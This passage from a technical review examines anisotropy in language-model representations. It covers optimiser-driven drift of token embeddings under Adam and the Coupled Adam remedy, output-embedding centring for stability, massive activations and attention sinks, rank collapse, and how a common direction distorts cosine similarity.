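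They argue that layer normalisation nearly always puts the origin outside the convex hull of the hidden states. It standardises each hidden state so that its coordinates sum to zero, which places all the standardised vectors in one hyperplane through the origin. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. This moves the hyperplane off the origin unless the ratios of bias to gain sum to exactly zero. The argument doesn't establish how far the hyperplane moves, and without biases the hyperplane still passes through the origin.

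Gao and colleagues show that if a token appears in only a few sentences, its best embedding is close to the best embedding for a token that never appears. Two rare tokens are missing from nearly the same sentences, so their embeddings should end up near each other. The proof holds all other parameters fixed and assumes that the loss on the sentences without the token curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

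Their remedy, a penalty on the average cosine between rows, raised the translation model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.30 to 28.38. Like the cosine penalty Meyer and Buys tested, it acts only indirectly on the spread. The table's singular values also became more even, but the paper doesn't mention centring, and shrinking the mean of an uncentred table would have this effect on its own. Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty is not enough to rule out degeneration. When Rudman and Eickhoff applied it to hidden states, it changed their mean but not their isotropy.

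### Is it only a shift?

Biś and colleagues (2021) replaced the cone with a simpler description, in which token embeddings share a shift away from the origin but are almost perfectly isotropic around their mean (as summarised in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025). The proposed cause of this shift is the "common enemy effect", in which each training step moves the embeddings of all the wrong tokens in the same direction, away from the current hidden state.

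Rudman and colleagues object that subtracting the mean cannot make a point cloud more isotropic, because it leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. They also reject the evidence, a rise in the partition score, saying that this score is close to 1 for any centred data.

The first objection is correct under the covariance definition. The second is slightly overstated, since the centred cloud with variances 4 and 1 scored only 0.22. But the partition score depends on the absolute size of the variances, which can be small in a token table. A centred Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions with variance 0.1 along one line and none elsewhere would have a partition score of exp(−0.05), or about 0.95, although its IsoScore is 0. A high partition score after centring is therefore weak evidence that the cloud's variance is equal in all directions.

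The shared-shift explanation could still be right. Rudman and colleagues agree with Biś and colleagues that embeddings need not form a narrow cone. Their low IsoScores come from hidden states, while Biś and colleagues studied the rows of token tables, so those scores can't settle the question either. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* provides more relevant evidence, an IsoScore of 0.08 for a small model's unembedding matrix. This corresponds to a participation ratio of about 32 in 384 dimensions, so that matrix, at least, is far from isotropic around its mean.

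Drift can also create real anisotropy if some tokens drift further than others. For example, if a cloud of points has variance 1 in each of 768 directions, moving every point 40 units in one direction leaves the IsoScore at 1. If half the points move 30 units and the other half 50, the mean still moves 40 units, but the variance in that direction rises by 100 and the IsoScore falls to 0.09. Both sides of the dispute could be partly right about the same embedding table, and measuring its IsoScore would show how much of the drift is uneven.

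### The gradients cancel

The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If wi is the row for token i, its probability is

pi = exp(wi · h) / sum over all tokens j of exp(wj · h)

The loss for one prediction is −log pt, where t is the right token. Substituting the formula gives

loss = −wt · h + log(sum over j of exp(wj · h))

The gradient with respect to a row is the direction in which changing that row raises the loss fastest. The first term contributes −h to the gradient for the right token and nothing to the others. The second contributes pi h for every token. Writing yi for a number that is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest:

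gradient for row i = (pi − yi) h

The probabilities and the yi each sum to 1, so the gradients over the whole vocabulary sum to (1 − 1)h = 0. The gradients for a batch of predictions also sum to zero, because each prediction contributes zero.

Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from each row. Because the gradients sum to zero across rows, so do the updates, and the mean row never moves. The same is true with momentum, which updates each row using a weighted sum of past gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk conclude that the common enemy effect is an incomplete explanation. Each wrong token does move away from h, by an amount proportional to its probability, but together these moves exactly cancel the right token's move towards h.

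Token embeddings can crowd together even if their mean stays fixed. If 99 rare tokens lie at −1 on a line and one common token lies at 99, the mean is zero, yet the average cosine is about 0.96 and the IsoScore is 0. The cancellation therefore explains why the mean stays fixed, but it doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' prediction that rare tokens cluster.

### Adam breaks the balance

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, called the second moment, and divides the update by its square root. Parameters with small gradients therefore take larger steps than they otherwise would. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moments for each token's row of the embedding matrix during training and found them roughly proportional to token frequency (a straight-line fit gave an average R² of 0.85). So a token 100 times rarer than another takes a step about ten times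 as large for the same gradient.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. For a hidden state h, the model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the most common token is correct. The updates below are multiples of h and leave out the learning rate and momentum. In this example, Adam divides each token's update by the square root of the token's frequency.

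| | Common | Less common | Rare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Plain gradient descent update | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Adam's scaling | 1.05 | 3.33 | 10.00 | |
| Adam update | 0.32 | −0.67 | −1.00 | −1.35 |

Under Adam, the mean row moves by a third of the sum, or −0.45h. This sum uses frequency as a stand-in for the second moment. Using the average squared gradients from this example instead (0.13, 0.094 and 0.018) gives a sum of −0.57, which is smaller in magnitude but still negative.

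The table covers only the most frequent outcome. When the rare token is correct, its row takes a large step towards h and the sum is positive. Weighting the three outcomes by their frequencies gives an average sum of −1.06. The average is negative because the model assigns the two rarer tokens probabilities higher than their frequencies. If its probabilities matched the frequencies, the average would be zero.

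Fixed scalings can therefore explain a drift early in training, when an untrained model spreads probability almost evenly and so overestimates the probability of rare tokens. They don't explain why the drift would continue once the predictions are good. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, attributes the continued drift to scalings that change from step to step. A token's second moment jumps when the token appears and decays until it appears again. Adam therefore divides the one large update towards h by a large number, and the many small updates away from h by smaller and smaller numbers.

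Kar also gives an exact formula for the change in each coordinate of the mean row at each step:

change in the mean = −learning rate × covariance of scaling and momentum

The covariance here is across the vocabulary, and momentum is the weighted sum of past gradients. In the three-token example, the gradient takes the place of momentum and the covariance is 0.45h, which agrees with the table.

Real hidden states vary across contexts, so their pushes on a token's embedding partly cancel unless the hidden states share a direction. They usually do, possibly for reasons unrelated to rare tokens. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) attributes the anisotropy of hidden states to the attention mechanism itself.

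Kar proves that Shampoo and Muon, which rescale whole matrices rather than single parameters, preserve the mean as plain gradient descent does. Kar also shows that Adafactor and Lion move the mean as Adam does. In a test with 512 classes, the methods that should preserve the mean changed it by no more than rounding error. Muon is popular, but it doesn't remove the drift in practice because developers usually apply it to the hidden layers and train the output layer with a version of Adam.

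### Which gradients matter most

In the three-token example, the rare token contributes −1.00 of the −1.35 total. Experiments on real text also point to rare tokens. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and sorted the vocabulary into frequent, medium and rare tokens. The rare group, 20% of the vocabulary, separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

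Freezing the rare rows at their starting values raised the partition score of the whole table from 0.293 to 0.739, and that of the frequent tokens from 0.426 to 0.840, even though the frequent rows were still training. Overall perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), hardly changed. For rare tokens it rose from 814 to 3,018, as expected when their rows are not trained.

To find out which part of training does the damage, Yu and colleagues split the gradient for a rare row into three parts:

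- a pull towards hidden states where that token is the right answer
- a push away from hidden states where the right answer is a common or medium token
- a push away from hidden states where the right answer is another rare token

Removing only the push from other rare tokens' hidden states barely helped, giving a partition score of 0.317. The main cause was the push from common and medium tokens' hidden states. The paper therefore introduces a method that weakens this push more for tokens that have appeared less often recently. In a longer comparison, the method raised the partition score from 0.377 to 0.813 and cut rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

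These results support the rare-token half of Gao and colleagues' explanation, but they don't separate the gradient's effect from the optimiser's. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the results to Adam enlarging rare tokens' updates. Under plain gradient descent, weakening one of the pushes would stop them from cancelling, and the mean embedding would start to move.

### Coupled Adam

Using the same scaling for every token should stop the drift if unequal scalings cause it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, which replaces the second moments of the token rows with their average over the vocabulary and uses ordinary Adam for all other parameters. In the three-token example, every scaling becomes 1.73 and the updates are 0.52, −0.35 and −0.17, which sum to zero.

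The experiments used GPT-2-style models with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters, trained on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, with three runs for each combination of model size, token count and optimiser. They also included single runs of models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. In the table below, word similarity is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between human ratings of word pairs and the cosine between the two words' embedding rows. The exp(−length) column shows what the partition score would be if it depended only on the length of the mean row.

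| Parameters, training tokens | Optimiser | Length of mean row | exp(−length) | Partition score | Word similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5B | Adam | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 15 | 3.14 |
| | Coupled | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 55 | 3.12 |
| 125M, 20B | Adam | 2.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 5 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 57 | 2.97 |
| 760M, 20B | Adam | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 3 | 2.68 |
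| | Coupled | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 58 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B, 26B | Adam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 53 | 2.433 |
| | Coupled | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 66 | 2.448 |
| 2.6B, 210B | Adam | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 54 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 67 | 2.129 |

There is strong evidence that Adam's second moment causes the drift. With ordinary Adam, the length of the mean row of the 125-million-parameter model's token table grows from 1.10 to 2.14 as the training data increases from 5 to 20 billion tokens. Coupling the second moments nearly removes the drift. Using gradient descent with momentum for the token table alone leaves a mean row of length 0.01 after 20 billion tokens.

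The partition scores add almost nothing to this because they are little more than another way to report the length of the mean row. In all 26 combinations of model, data and optimiser, the score is within 0.07 of exp(−length). The score can also be misleading. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk enlarged Coupled Adam's steps by a factor of 5.7, it fell to 0.01, although the mean row was only 6% as long as a typical row. With ordinary Adam, the score was 0.10 and the mean row was 82% as long as a typical row.

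The results therefore don't show whether Coupled Adam raises IsoScore. It could, because unlike centring, it changes how far each row moves and so can change the covariance. Under ordinary Adam, rarer tokens tend to have longer rows, with a correlation of −0.66 between length and frequency in the 125-million-parameter model after 20 billion tokens. That would fit a drift that moves some tokens further than others. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that IsoScore ignores the mean, but they don't report IsoScore values. They report instead that the smallest singular value rose from 0.3% to 1.7% of the largest. This ratio can't replace IsoScore, because the largest singular value of an uncentred table includes the mean.

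The word-similarity scores also don't establish that the embeddings are spread more evenly. A strong common direction distorts cosine similarities, so removing it may account for most of the rise from 5 to 57. Subtracting the mean from ordinary Adam's embeddings after training and comparing their scores would test this, but that comparison is missing.

### Why might the loss fall?

The loss improved in most of the smaller models but got slightly worse in the two large models trained on less data. With four times as much data, the large models improved by 0.001 and 0.002, but each was run only once, so differences this small could be noise.

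Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix leaves the probabilities unchanged, so drift cannot affect the loss in a model with separate input and output tables and no weight decay (a rule that shrinks parameters at every step). Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used one table for both input and output, so in their models the drift also changed the vectors entering the first layer. The table therefore also received gradients through the input, and those need not sum to zero. They suspect that this is why the 2.6-billion-parameter model still drifted under Coupled Adam.

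Shravan found a long mean row in the embedding matrix of gpt-oss-120b. In that model, the embedding matrix receives no gradients from the output layer, so the long mean row must have another cause.

Coupled Adam also corrects a different fault, which does affect predictions. Kar analysed RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, in a simple model that learns only the frequency of each token. Training settles on too low a probability for rare tokens, because the scaling weakens the step that follows each appearance. If a token appears at regular intervals, the ratio of its predicted probability to its true frequency is approximately

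κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1))

Here κ is the number of steps between a token's appearances, multiplied by 1 − β2, where β2 controls how slowly the second moment decays. The ratio is 0.77 when κ is 1 and 0.03 when κ is 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the updates in both directions by the same factor. When tokens appeared at random intervals, as they do in text, the bias for large κ was larger than the formula predicts. Coupled Adam and plain gradient descent nearly eliminated the bias.

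This bias probably explains only a small part of the improvement in loss from 3.03 to 2.97. Those experiments used batches of about 100,000 tokens and a β2 of 0.95, so κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in two million. Such tokens contribute little to the average loss. Centring wouldn't fix the bias either, since subtracting the mean row doesn't change any prediction.

### Centring the output embeddings

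Drift can cause problems on a real computer even when it wouldn't change the probabilities in exact arithmetic. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) connects it to a known instability in which the scores grow until training breaks down. The average score over the vocabulary is the dot product of the mean row with the hidden state, so a long mean row can make all the scores large.

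Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. If one of 11 tokens has a score of 128.5 and the others have 128, its probability is 0.142. Rounding 128.5 down to 128 reduces that probability to 0.091.

Stollenwerk and colleagues tested two ways to keep the mean token embedding near zero. One subtracts the mean embedding from every embedding after each training step. The other adds a small penalty to the loss, based on the squared length of the mean embedding. They compared both with three existing methods in models of 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. High learning rates in small models reproduce instabilities that appear in much larger models.

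They measured how far the final loss exceeded the best loss, on average over the learning rates, so lower values mean more stable training. For the largest model with separate tables, the results were:

| Method | Average excess loss |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 |
| Penalty on the overall size of the scores (z-loss) | 0.109 |
| Squashing scores into a fixed range (soft-capping) | 0.073 |
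| Subtracting the mean row | 0.061 |
| Penalty on the mean row | 0.056 |

Stollenwerk and colleagues treat the last three methods as equally good because breakdowns are partly due to chance. They list the models as having no bias terms. If that includes the normalisation layers, Gao and colleagues' argument from layer normalisation doesn't apply to these models, yet the mean embedding still grew long at high learning rates when none of the methods was used.

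The paper attributes the instability to anisotropic embeddings, but its definition of isotropy, given in a footnote, depends on the mean. When the input and output embeddings have separate tables, subtracting the mean row from the output table does not change the covariance or, apart from rounding, the loss and the gradients. The gain in stability is therefore evidence that a common direction can be harmful in finite precision, but it is evidence neither for nor against making the variance around the mean even. When the input and output share one table, subtracting the mean also changes the model's input vectors, but the stability results were similar.

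## Why do hidden states concentrate in a few directions?

Hidden states often have most of their variance along one or two directions, and they usually also share a direction. These two properties seem to have different causes. In the middle layers of many decoders, a few tokens with very large vectors are enough to concentrate the variance. These tokens can't explain the shared direction, which some researchers attribute to the attention mechanism.

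### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Outlier dimensions, coordinates with far larger values than the rest, occur in text models as well as in the speech model XLSR-53. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* cites a 2021 finding that almost all of BERT's vectors have large values in the same two coordinates. These shared values are enough to give the vectors a common direction. If two coordinates equal 10 in every vector and the other 766 vary around zero with variance 0.1, the average cosine similarity between vectors is about 0.72. The IsoScore is still almost 1, because the two constant coordinates add no variance.

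Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) connected these coordinates to token frequency in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* adds, citing the same work, that outlier dimensions help produce strong attention patterns.

In decoders, the most extreme values appear in only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that single coordinates can be a thousand to a million times their typical size, mostly in the first token of a text and in delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

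### One long vector can dominate the spectrum

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single very long vector forces a layer's hidden states to concentrate along one direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Project every vector onto the direction of the first one. The first vector contributes M to the sum of squared projections, and each other vector contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle to the first. The square of the largest singular value, σ1, is the largest such sum over all directions, so

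σ1² ≥ M + αR

where α is an average of those squared cosines, weighted by squared length. Even if α is 0, the top direction's share of the total is at least M/(M + R). In a text of 512 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 95%.

The theorem uses uncentred vectors, but centring makes little difference here. If the other 511 vectors average zero, subtracting the mean removes only 0.2% of the long vector's contribution. The first component still accounts for 95% of the variance, and the participation ratio (PR) is at most about 1.1. The average cosine between random pairs can stay near 0, because the long vector appears in only about one pair in 256 and cosine doesn't depend on length. A massive activation can therefore push IsoScore almost to 0 without giving the tokens a common direction.

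To test this in practice, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school maths problems through six decoders with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. In the layers where the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy of the squared singular values fell sharply. Across layers, changes in the vector's length and changes in the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

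They then deleted what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This is good evidence that the long vector causes the extra concentration. The amount of concentration that remained is less clear, because the paper describes the entropy both as normalised and as a number of bits. If 0.5 means bits, the uncentred vectors still had an effective rank of only about 1.4.

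Massive activations appear in early layers and vanish near the end, which could explain why the first component's share of the variance follows a bell-shaped curve across the layers of decoders. They could also explain why two components covered 98% of the variance in the Qwen3 models that Holmström and colleagues measured, if the sampled tokens included first tokens or delimiters. Repeating the measurement without those tokens would be an easy test. The average cosine of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B needs a separate explanation.

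### How a token becomes enormous

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the extreme values in the hidden states of seven Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward networks. Later blocks add much smaller amounts to the same coordinates, so the extreme values persist until blocks near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward network in layer 7 adds the extreme values, and blocks in layers 35 and 36 offset them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

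The amplifier is a kind of feed-forward network that computes two sets of linear projections of its input and multiplies them together. A non-linear function normally modifies one set first, but for the tokens that receive extreme values, this function hardly changes anything. Each output coordinate is then a quadratic function of the input. For the coordinates with extreme values, one direction s dominates that function:

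output ≈ λ (s · h)² = λn cos²(angle between s and h)

Here h is the normalised input, whose length is √n, and λ is a large constant. In Llama 2 7B, n is 4,096. A vector in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096, so the output is around λ. If the cosine is 0.5, the output is 1,024 times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they grow together in nearly fixed proportions.

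First tokens reach this direction because they can attend only to themselves. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to them in every text, and training can shape that map to push their vectors towards s. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item first in turn, and in every model at least 98.4% of them produced massive activations. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values. Delimiters behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in some early attention heads.

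### Why training produces the extreme values

An attention head gives each token a query, a key and a value, which are linear functions of the token's normalised hidden state. A softmax turns the dot products of a token's query with the keys into weights that sum to 1, and the head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is, which researchers call an attention sink.

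Massive activations make it easy for a head to learn an attention sink. Normalisation shrinks a long vector to ordinary length, leaving little except its few extreme coordinates. These coordinates have nearly fixed proportions, so all tokens with massive activations end up with almost the same normalised vector. Their keys are therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that score highly against them. If the sink token's value is close to zero, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing, so attending to the sink effectively turns the head off.

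Sinks don't require extreme values, however. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. In this table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are across heads:

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |
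| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Squashing each coordinate separately instead of normalising | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The last three designs predict text as well as the standard one. Letting the hidden state control a gate on each head's output also nearly eliminated the extreme values, with little increase in perplexity. Massive activations therefore depend on the design, and good prediction doesn't require them. Sun and colleagues don't report the covariance spectra of these models, so we don't know how much more isotropic they became.

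Researchers still disagree about why training favors the extreme values. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that massive activations don't form when attention has its own learned bias parameters. This suggests that a model uses the extreme values to store a constant when it has nowhere else to store it.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes a different reason for massive activations. When many tokens attend to the first one, gradients from all of them flow back to it. Making a vector 1,000 times as long makes the gradient through its normalisation 1,000 times as small, so a massive activation shrinks the very large gradient that would otherwise reach the layers below. Reducing the gradient through the attention values suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. This happened even when the change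 affected only the backward pass, which is strong evidence that gradients help cause massive activations. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, which concerns the model's computation rather than its training.

### Is a common direction inherent to attention?

In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) tested whether rare tokens cause high cosine similarity between hidden states. They measured the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states in models that build their vectors from characters or bytes, including CANINE and ByT5. Rare tokens should affect these models less, and those that also predict characters or bytes have no large vocabulary of rare tokens to push away. Every model had a high average cosine in at least one layer, and the models that used only characters or bytes tended to have even higher values.

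The average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer of three families of speech transformers. Image models gave mixed results. The average stayed low in every layer of ViT, a standard vision transformer, and near zero in MiT, another vision transformer. It was also low in most of the convolutional networks tested for comparison, including CvT, a vision transformer with added convolutions. ViT, MiT and CvT are therefore evidence that a model can use attention and still have a low average cosine.

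The experiments so far show that rare tokens aren't the only cause. They are weaker evidence on whether attention is the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's comparison of layers within Jamba2 is more direct evidence that attention concentrates variance, but a larger first component isn't the same as a higher average cosine.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether the average cosine rises and falls with the length of the mean vector across a model's layers. In several models it doesn't, and they concluded that drift away from the origin can't always explain anisotropy. But the average cosine can be high only if the vectors share a direction. Their test can fail to detect that direction because it uses the mean's raw length, which also grows when the vectors get longer.

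For image models, the 2023 version of the paper reports the correlation in some convolutional networks but not in transformers, while the 2024 version reports it in transformers but generally not in convolutional networks. Because the two versions conflict, neither result should be given much weight.

### From a shared direction to sharp attention

The 2024 version, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, proposes that training favours attention that focuses on a few tokens, and that a common direction makes such sharp attention easier. In the first experiment supporting this, Godey and colleagues fed an untrained BERT layer 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings, added the same vector b to every embedding, and gradually made b longer. The output vectors always had a slightly higher average cosine than the input vectors. Attention became sharper as b grew, though only slightly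 when b was short.

The algebra of attention explains the sharpening. Write each query as the mean query q̄ plus a deviation ai, and each key as the mean key k̄ plus a deviation bj. The score of token i for token j is proportional to

q̄ · k̄ + ai · k̄ + q̄ · bj + ai · bj

The first two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. Scores of 51 and 52 give the same weights as scores of 1 and 2. The third term differs between keys but is the same for every query, so a long mean query makes all tokens attend more to the same keys, as in an attention sink. In the untrained layer, adding b lengthens the mean query without changing the deviations between keys, so the third term grows and attention sharpens.

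The second piece of evidence is that the mean query and mean key of most heads gradually lined up across training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models released for research. They pointed the same way in the early layers and opposite ways in the last ones, while attention generally became sharper. Godey and colleagues argue that this alignment helps attention to focus by making the product q̄ · k̄ large in size. But that product is one of the terms that cancel, so alignment can help only indirectly, if the keys also vary along their common direction and so make the third term large.

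The mean query can also be long when the mean hidden state is zero. In BERT, the mean query is WQx̄ + bQ, where WQ is a learned matrix, x̄ is the mean hidden state and bQ is a learned bias, so the bias alone could make it long. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The algebra shows that a common direction can sharpen attention, but it is still a conjecture that training creates this direction because it sharpens attention.

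### The large Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They found that these models "optimize their final Layer Norm for isotropy", and that anisotropic models do not develop during training the way earlier theories predicted.

Machina and Mercer disagree with Godey and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Machina and Mercer define isotropy as a uniform distribution around the origin. The Ecosyste.ms description of their code, *isotropy_transformers*, mentions partition function results and a fast method for computing cosines. Both papers therefore rely on measures that respond strongly to a common direction, and neither result establishes how evenly the variance is spread.

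The main difference between the two studies is probably which layers they measured. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* lists Machina and Mercer's paper among studies of last-layer vectors, which fits their emphasis on the final normalisation. Godey and colleagues looked at every layer and counted a model as anisotropic if some of its layers were. The final layer norm's learned gains can shrink an outlier dimension, and its learned biases can cancel the mean. A model can therefore carry a strong common direction through all its layers and remove it in the last step.

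Other measurements fit this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and low entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Pythia-1.4B had a lower IsoScore than a state-space model of the same size.

Most trained transformers have a common direction in at least one layer, including models without a large vocabulary of rare tokens, and attention could plausibly encourage this. But a common direction is not inherent in the sense that every transformer must have one. The large Pythia models don't have one in their output, and MiT doesn't have one in any layer.

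### Rank collapse

Averaging in attention also pulls vectors together. Without a residual connection, which adds each block's output to its input, a token's new vector is a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gives weight 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. They move to 0.25 and 0.75, so the gap halves. After ten such layers, the gap is about 0.001. Researchers call this rank collapse, because the matrix of hidden states approaches a rank-1 matrix whose rows are all the same.

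In an encoder, where every token can attend to every other, the collapse speeds up. If the gaps between tokens have size g, their queries and keys also differ by amounts proportional to g, so the differences in attention weights between two tokens are proportional to g². Those weights average values that differ by about g, so the new gap is proportional to g³. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 in one layer and to a billionth in the next. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved the general result that pure attention loses rank doubly exponentially with depth.

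This argument for the faster rate doesn't apply to decoders, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention weights stay different even when the vectors are alike. The vectors can still collapse. If each token weights itself and all earlier tokens equally, the first token keeps its vector and the others move towards it. The LessWrong post *transformers resist their own architecture* describes a related model in which normalisation places the tokens on a sphere and attention makes them interact like particles.

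Residual connections prevent the simplest form of collapse, in which different tokens end up with the same vector. Suppose attention computes (3, 3) for two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a residual connection, both tokens become (3, 3). A residual connection adds the original vectors back, giving (4, 3) and (3, 4). The difference between the tokens is unchanged, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.96. A residual connection can therefore preserve the spread of the hidden states and still let a common direction build up. This may be why the outputs of the untrained BERT layer were more alike than its inputs, since untrained attention is close to uniform and gives every token nearly the same average.

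Feed-forward networks process each token separately, so they don't average tokens together. They can also stretch small differences between tokens. For example, a network that multiplies distances by 10 along some direction turns a gap of 0.01 into 0.1. But no feed-forward network can separate two identical vectors. Normalisation can also help keep tokens distinct, as Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues showed in 2024.

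Low effective rank in a trained model is therefore not necessarily rank collapse. With a massive activation, one token lies very far from the rest, but the others can still differ in hundreds of directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that massive activations protect against too much averaging. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens, and attention sinks then stop much of this mixing in the middle layers. They show that sinks and massive activations appear together, but the protective role remains a hypothesis.

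### Frequent tokens and the direction of gradients

Bernas and colleagues looked for the cause of anisotropy in how training updates the weights. They first measured how far each token's row in the embedding matrix was, on average, from its mean position across checkpoints saved after the early phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and this average distance. In the two EuroBERT encoders, the correlations were weaker, at about −0.2 and +0.1.

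They interpret EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same pattern, and suggest that its training task and balanced mix of languages reduce the effect of frequency. For the larger model, though, the average trend has the opposite sign. The trend in the decoders may also reflect the optimiser, because Adam gives rare tokens larger steps for the same gradient. Repeating the measurement with Coupled Adam would help separate the two explanations.

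The theory assumes that the vectors near any point cluster tightly around a centre and lie close to a smooth surface with limited curvature. Over short distances, such a surface is almost flat. For example, moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 shifts a point by about 0.1 along the tangent at the starting point, but only 0.005 away from it. In general, if the tangent part of a displacement has size t, the part perpendicular to the surface has size of order t².

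The weight gradient of a linear layer is an average of products between its input vectors and the gradients passed back from later layers. Bernas and colleagues show that the tangential part of this weight gradient is at most of order t and the perpendicular part is at most of order t². They conclude that the perpendicular part is smaller by a factor of order t.

That last step doesn't follow, because the tangent part can be far below its upper limit. At a minimum of the loss, for example, its contributions cancel to zero. The conclusion also requires assuming that the tangent part stays near its limit. Bernas and colleagues then argue informally, without a proof, for a feedback loop in which larger updates make the model rely more on tangent directions, which in turn attract larger gradients.

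Their experiments cover ten models. For chosen tokens and layers, they used the leading principal components of hidden states from early checkpoints to approximate the tangent directions. They compared the gradient's squared size per dimension between those directions and an equal number of perpendicular ones. For the input to EuroBERT-610M's last layer, the squared size per dimension was 20.6 times as large in the leading directions as in the perpendicular ones early in training, and 1.6 times as large late in training. Early in training, removing the leading directions at the middle layer raised the gradient's IsoScore\* by 24%, while removing the perpendicular ones lowered it by 0.2%.

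Much of the concentration of weight updates in the leading principal components may be automatic. The weight gradient contains the input vectors, so it tends to be larger in directions where the inputs vary more, which are the leading principal components. Even random gradient signals would produce this pattern. A better control would shuffle the gradient signals among tokens while keeping the inputs fixed. Without it, the experiments show that high-variance directions receive large weight updates, but not why those directions had high variance to begin with.

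## When can similarities and directions in an anisotropic space be trusted?

Researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity to find related texts, and they compare directions inside a model to learn how it represents concepts. Both comparisons can fail in an anisotropic space, because a few large coordinates may determine most of the result. A direction that the vectors share usually does less harm, because it inflates the similarities but mostly preserves their order, and it is easy to subtract.

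### One coordinate against many

A cosine is a dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so a coordinate that dominates the dot product also dominates the cosine. Suppose two sentences with similar meanings have vectors x = (3, 1) and y = (3, 0), and a sentence with the opposite meaning has z = (−3, −1). The cosine is 0.95 between x and y and −1 between x and z.

Adding a third coordinate of 30 to each vector changes the cosines to 0.9995 for y and 0.978 for z. The vector y still ranks above z, though 0.978 looks like a close match. Subtracting 30 from the third coordinate restores the original scores.

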